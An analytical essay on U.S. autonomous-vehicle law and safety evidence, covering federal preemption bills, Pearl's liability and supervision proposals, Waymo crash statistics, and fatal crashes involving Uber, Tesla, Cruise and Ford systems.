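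The clause would affect Pearl's two targets differently. Operator provisions are traffic law, so Georgia could still ticket the passenger. A state rule that forbids the sale of cars without a manual override would probably be preempted. It is less clear whether the clause would preempt a rule requiring a person to sit ready in the driver's seat. Defenders would say the rule governs operation, while a company selling cars without a driver's seat would say it bans the cars' design.

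The bill's override provision is better than the District of Columbia's. A car built only for driverless use must let a passenger order a safe stop and then get out. If the car has this feature, no federal standard could require manual controls that serve only a human driver. A frightened passenger could therefore stop the car but would have no way to take the wheel from a system that is driving correctly. At Level 3, where a human has to take over, the system must give enough warning to make that safe. These provisions are close to Pearl's recommendation that rules be fitted to each level of automation.

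A separate bill, the $580 billion BUILD America 250 Act, covers trucks and buses. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one driven by a human. A Level 3 truck would need a human in the driver's seat. At higher levels, a human would have to be on board only for certain cargo or passengers, mainly hazardous materials and children. The bill would also confirm that existing federal preemption of state truck-safety law extends to automated trucks.

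Neither bill had become law by September 2026, when Congress ran out of time to renew the wider transportation program and extended the existing law to December 11, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), a bulletin from APTA, the public transit industry's association. Wilson (2026), in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, reported in mid-September that BUILD America 250 was still pending. The House energy committee, which handles car safety, had sent a different vehicle bill to the full House in May, but Peters and colleagues note that it contained no major provisions on automated vehicles. In the Senate, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz hoped to include a section on them in a bill that the committee had not yet released when the Miami Herald reported his remarks. Any bill that has not passed by the start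 of January 2027 will lapse when this Congress ends.

### Who should decide

Supporters of preemption make much the same arguments that manufacturers made in 2016. In *Chairman Cruz*, the Senate Commerce Committee blames slow adoption on the lack of clear federal standards and on a patchwork of "inconsistent and often conflicting" state rules. An industry group representing Waymo and others has pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

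This argument has some merit, but Waymo's expansion weakens it. *Regulating Robotaxis* lists its service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Those cities are in five states, whose laws differ on whether the operator is the system, its owner, or the person who sets the car going. These differences did not keep Waymo out, though they may be a greater burden for a smaller company and surely are for a truck that crosses three states in a day. The bill also would not remove the burden that Pearl stressed, of programming a car to obey every state's traffic law, because it lists compliance with state and local traffic law among the things an automated driving system must be able to do.

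Opponents doubt that the federal government would adequately replace the state rules it removed. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the bill's assertion of federal authority "broad and unnecessary". Unions also oppose it. Opponents have a good argument, because a document that the manufacturer writes about its own product would override a state's ban, and NHTSA would not have to approve or even read the document before the car went on sale. The case for a single national rule is also much weaker without a national rule to apply, and the bill would not require NHTSA to issue its safety-case standard until September 2027.

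The sharpest current dispute in the states is over trucks. California long barred automated vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds from its roads, and in 2025 its motor vehicle department proposed to let companies test them. In August 2026 Teamsters California, a union body, sued the department over its new regulations (Jenkins 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). The industry says that driverless trucks would save lives and make up for a shortage of drivers. Its critics say the trucks are dangerous and will take drivers' jobs. A safety standard can settle only the argument about danger. A union that fears for its members' jobs would have reason to oppose even a perfectly safe truck, and federal preemption would remove the state forum where it has the most influence.

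Large trucking companies praised the federal framework, while an advocate for smaller operators had misgivings, according to Marquette's *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking* (2026).

### Pearl's later proposals

In her 2017 article, Pearl explained why passengers should not be liable but said less about who should pay the cyclist. In *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019), she proposed a voluntary no-fault fund for people hurt in crashes involving fully autonomous vehicles. NHTSA would run the fund, and a tax on sales of the vehicles would pay for it. Because the fund is no-fault, the cyclist would have to show that the crash injured him, but not that the passenger was careless or the software was defective. That would remove the expense that makes a modest claim against a manufacturer hard to pursue.

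The funding is the weak point, because a flat tax would charge a careful manufacturer as much per car as a careless one. The fund would therefore do less than lawsuits to reward safety, unless the tax rose with a company's crash record. A sales tax also works only if companies sell these cars. Waymo sells rides, so Congress would have to tax miles or fleet size instead. Congress has so far shown little interest in replacing lawsuits, and the SELF DRIVE Act expressly preserves them.

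In 2020 Pearl argued that legal scholars, herself included, overestimate how much law matters to the future of driverless cars compared with cost, convenience and personal preference. The early state laws give her fairly good support. Florida allowed anyone with a driver's license to use an autonomous car from 2012, but there was none to buy for years because no company had a working car at a price people would pay.

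Pearl's earlier claim that operator and override provisions were holding the technology back looks weak, because a rule about who gets a traffic ticket can hardly have deterred buyers when no driverless cars were on sale. Law matters more once the cars exist. California's permits, for example, determine whether a finished robotaxi can carry passengers there.

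## What the safety record shows about her premise

Pearl's recommendation to do without standby drivers depends on the claim that fully autonomous cars are far safer than human drivers. In 2017 nobody had the data to show this. There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do in the cities where they run. The evidence on deaths and on other companies' cars is still thin.

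### The evidence available in 2017

In *Hands on the Wheel*, her 2018 article on semi-autonomous cars, Pearl wrote that human error causes about 94 percent of traffic accidents. She expected fully autonomous cars to prevent many of those accidents because they would never be drunk, distracted or drowsy. She also quoted a projection that 1,100 fewer people would die if a tenth of vehicles were autonomous, and 21,700 fewer if nine-tenths were. The second figure is about two-thirds of all American road deaths in 2013. The projection depends on the assumption that autonomous cars drive well, so it can't be used as evidence of their safety.

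The 94 percent figure comes from a federal survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators normally gave each crash a single "critical reason". NHTSA's fact sheet *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) describes this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, and often the last in a chain of failures. Investigators assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, the vehicle in 2 percent and the environment in 2 percent, and could not assign it in the rest. The fact sheet warns against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

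If a driver came over a hill at dusk on an unlit road and braked a second too late for a stalled truck, the survey would probably record a driver error. Street lighting, a lower speed limit or automatic brakes might each have prevented the crash, but the 94 percent figure doesn't reflect that. The investigators also inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed many mechanical faults.

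Another problem is that the survey covered only crashes, not the far more numerous occasions when a driver avoided one. As long as humans do all the driving, a human will make the last mistake before most crashes, however good the drivers are.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used the same survey to estimate how many crashes automation might prevent. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) attributes 23 percent of the crashes purely to errors of perception and 10 percent to drivers who were drunk, ill or asleep. Cars with perfect sensors would avoid that third. The other two-thirds mostly involved misjudging a gap, driving too fast, or swerving badly, and a computer could make the same mistakes unless its designers prevented them.

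According to Fudzilla, an industry-backed group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, replied that the share rises to 72 percent if the cars also avoid speeding and obey traffic law. That is a fair point, because companies do program their cars to obey the law. But both estimates leave out any new crashes the software might cause.

Pearl could have known about the problem with the 94 percent figure, because Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013) had already pointed out that a critical reason may not be a cause. NHTSA did not remove the figure from its materials until 2022, within days of Jennifer Homendy calling it misleading that January, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes.

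### How many miles would prove it

The direct way to find out whether driverless cars are safer is to drive them and count the crashes. In 2016, RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles that would take in *Driving to Safety*.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless car is equally dangerous, its chance of going *n* miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent at about 275 million miles, so a fleet would need to go that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

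Measuring an improvement takes much longer. If the cars were 20 percent less deadly than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the same level of confidence. The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive that far.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own by 2015, with trained operators ready to take over. They had been in eleven crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. But human drivers average about one death per 92 million miles, so 1.3 million miles without a death was too few to show whether Google's cars were less deadly. A 2016 comparison that Kalra and Paddock cite found that Google's cars might have fewer minor crashes than human drivers, but they had driven too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

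So the research Pearl referred to, a growing body of work suggesting that fully autonomous cars were far safer, could not have measured their effect on deaths. This doesn't mean that regulators should have waited for proof. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programs and rules designed to change as the evidence came in. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argued against holding the cars back until they were nearly perfect. That argument requires only that the cars be somewhat safer than human drivers, which is a more modest premise than Pearl's.

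### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so their record tests Pearl's premise directly. The basic method is to compare the number of crashes Waymo reports to NHTSA with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The main comparisons include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

The table shows the main results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes the smallest study, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the one based on insurance claims. The others come from Waymo's account of its 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* and from Waymo's latest update, which covers the period through June 2026.

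| Driverless miles | Who did the analysis | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million (2024) | Waymo | 55% in police-reported crashes, 80% in injury crashes |
| 25.3 million (2024) | Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re | 88% in property-damage claims, 92% in injury claims |
| 56.7 million (2025) | Waymo, in a peer-reviewed journal | 96% in injury crashes at intersections, 92% in those that hurt pedestrians, 82% in those that hurt cyclists |
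| 270 million (2026) | Waymo | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in crashes with serious injury or worse |

In the latest update, the 82 percent reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. This implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports that an update three months earlier put that reduction at 94 percent, or 45 fewer crashes. That implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 48. Even if Waymo had been lucky and would normally have had eight or nine, the reduction would still be over 80 percent.

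The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober, experienced driver in a new car. The insurance study partly addressed this by also comparing Waymo with recent cars that had modern driver-assistance features. The reductions barely changed, to 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries. That comparison still included bad drivers, but it suggests that Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars.

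A more serious limit is where and in what conditions the cars have driven. The latest update covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, none of which has a snowy winter. Waymo's human benchmark is also for surface streets, so the comparison cannot show how its cars would do on a rural highway at night. These gaps matter less for claims about Level 4 cars, which are meant to operate only within set limits, than for claims about fully autonomous cars everywhere.

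Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles. Waymo's mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. If the cars cut deaths by 80 percent, about as much as they cut injuries, it would take roughly 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing it. At the 4 million miles a week that Alvarez reports, Waymo could reach that total around the end of 2027.

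Waymo did nearly all of this analysis itself. Outsiders can check its crash counts against the reports that companies have had to file with NHTSA since 2021, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, using every company's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. This method can't show how often the cars crash, but the results fit Waymo's finding that the cars are especially good at avoiding intersection collisions and crashes that involve no other vehicle.

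### Other companies' cars

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared two Level 4 robotaxi services in San Francisco, Waymo and General Motors' Cruise, with human ride-hail drivers in the city. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often. The samples were small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but only Waymo's results supported Pearl's premise.

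Cruise's worst crash came on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

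A human driver started that crash, and a careful person at the wheel might not have avoided the collision either. But most people would have stayed where they were after hitting someone. The 94 percent figure doesn't reflect mistakes like this one, which humans seldom make.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found far worse results for an experimental system in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software designed for Level 4, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. The result shows that a car designed for Level 4 can still be very dangerous, but it is weak evidence about the cars that passengers can hail today, because no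 company runs a large taxi service on this software.

Tesla publishes favorable figures too, but for cars supervised by a human driver. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), against 0.23 million for the average American driver. Tesla's figure measures the system and its driver together, so it cannot show how the car would perform alone. The comparison is also between Tesla's customers and everyone on the road.

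### What crash rates leave out

A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine does not appear in crash statistics unless something hits it. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews. Waymo cars malfunctioned in the city during a power outage in December 2025 and were involved in traffic jams on July 4, 2026. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had championed the company's growth, then backed a bill in Congress to rein in driverless cars, especially around emergency crews.

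Human drivers also block ambulances, but they seldom all do so at once for the same reason, whereas hundreds of cars with the same software can all get stuck when the traffic lights go out. The crash studies don't cover harm to patients whose ambulances arrive late. These harms are probably small next to the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, but nobody has measured them well enough to be sure.

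### Pearl on the cars already on sale

Pearl also argued that humans are poor supervisors of automation, and she had better evidence for this. In *Hands on the Wheel*, she describes a study in which twelve people each spent up to an hour on a test track in a Level 2 car that steered itself and controlled its own speed. Their only job was to watch the road. They looked away about a third of the time, and some read or watched movies. Four of the twelve spent at least 73 percent more time looking away than when they drove with cruise control alone, while others showed no increase.

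A test of twelve people on a closed track, where little could hit them, cannot show how often drivers look away on a real highway. But the result fits a May 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but the driver did nothing. NHTSA found no defect and blamed a long period of distraction.

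Pearl thought this was too easy on the manufacturer, because paying attention with nothing to do is hard for anyone. She accused regulators of preparing for fully autonomous cars that nobody could buy while neglecting the semi-autonomous ones already on the road. She proposed three federal remedies:

- **Premarket approval.** Congress would let NHTSA review Level 2 systems before sale, so that companies could not test unfinished systems on customers and then blame them for not watching.
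- **Attention warnings.** Every Level 2 car would have to monitor its driver, give standard warnings, and slow down or stop if the driver ignored them. Consumer Reports had found that a Tesla could go more than three minutes without hands on the wheel before it gave a warning.
- **Honest names.** Manufacturers could not use names like "Autopilot" that suggest the car needs no supervision.

She acknowledged contrary evidence from NHTSA, which had reported that Teslas crashed almost 40 percent less often after receiving Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. But that comparison covered all driving before and after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. In 2019 the consultancy Quality Control Systems obtained the data and found that most of the cars lacked complete mileage records.

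Two crashes in 2024 strengthen the case for her proposal on attention warnings. Ford cars on BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. NTSB (2026) found that both drivers had relied too much on the system and that Ford's driver monitoring could not distinguish someone watching the road from someone looking at a phone held up in front of it. There were still no federal performance standards for Level 2 systems. A rule that only required monitoring would not have been enough, because these cars already had it. Homendy said that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements", according to Spotlight PA (2026).

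### Tempe and Key Largo

Two other deaths show how the law treats a human who was supposed to be watching. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The self-driving system had trouble recognizing Herzberg and then failed to predict that she would cross. Uber's backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to intervene in such cases but had apparently been watching *The Voice*, according to DeArman's *The Wild, Wild West*. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's computer was driving.

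Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The company asked the judge to set the verdict aside and said it would appeal.

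In both cases the human was already required to watch but did not. A passenger in a Level 4 car has even less reason to pay attention, so a law like the District of Columbia's, which requires that passenger to be ready to take control at any moment, is unlikely to prevent many crashes. The cases support Pearl's doubts about relying on people who have nothing to do.

These crashes do not support Pearl's stronger claim that human intervention can make things worse. Herzberg might have lived if Vasquez had been looking at the road, and so might Benavides Leon if McGee had been. The Tempe crash is a good reason to supervise unproven cars better, perhaps with a second employee on board and a camera on the driver, but not to take the driver out of a prototype.

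For finished Level 4 cars, Waymo's record supports Pearl much better than any of these crashes do. Its cars achieved their low injury rate with nobody at the wheel, so a standby driver could at most have prevented some of the remaining crashes. Chen and Shladover also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than test cars with a human supervisor. But the supervised cars came from several companies, and their systems were probably less advanced, so the comparison cannot isolate the supervisor's effect.

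Companies have better data for testing the claim. After a test driver takes over, they can work out what the car would have done otherwise. If they published how many takeovers prevented a crash and how many caused or nearly caused one, the counts would show whether Pearl was right to worry about people grabbing the wheel.
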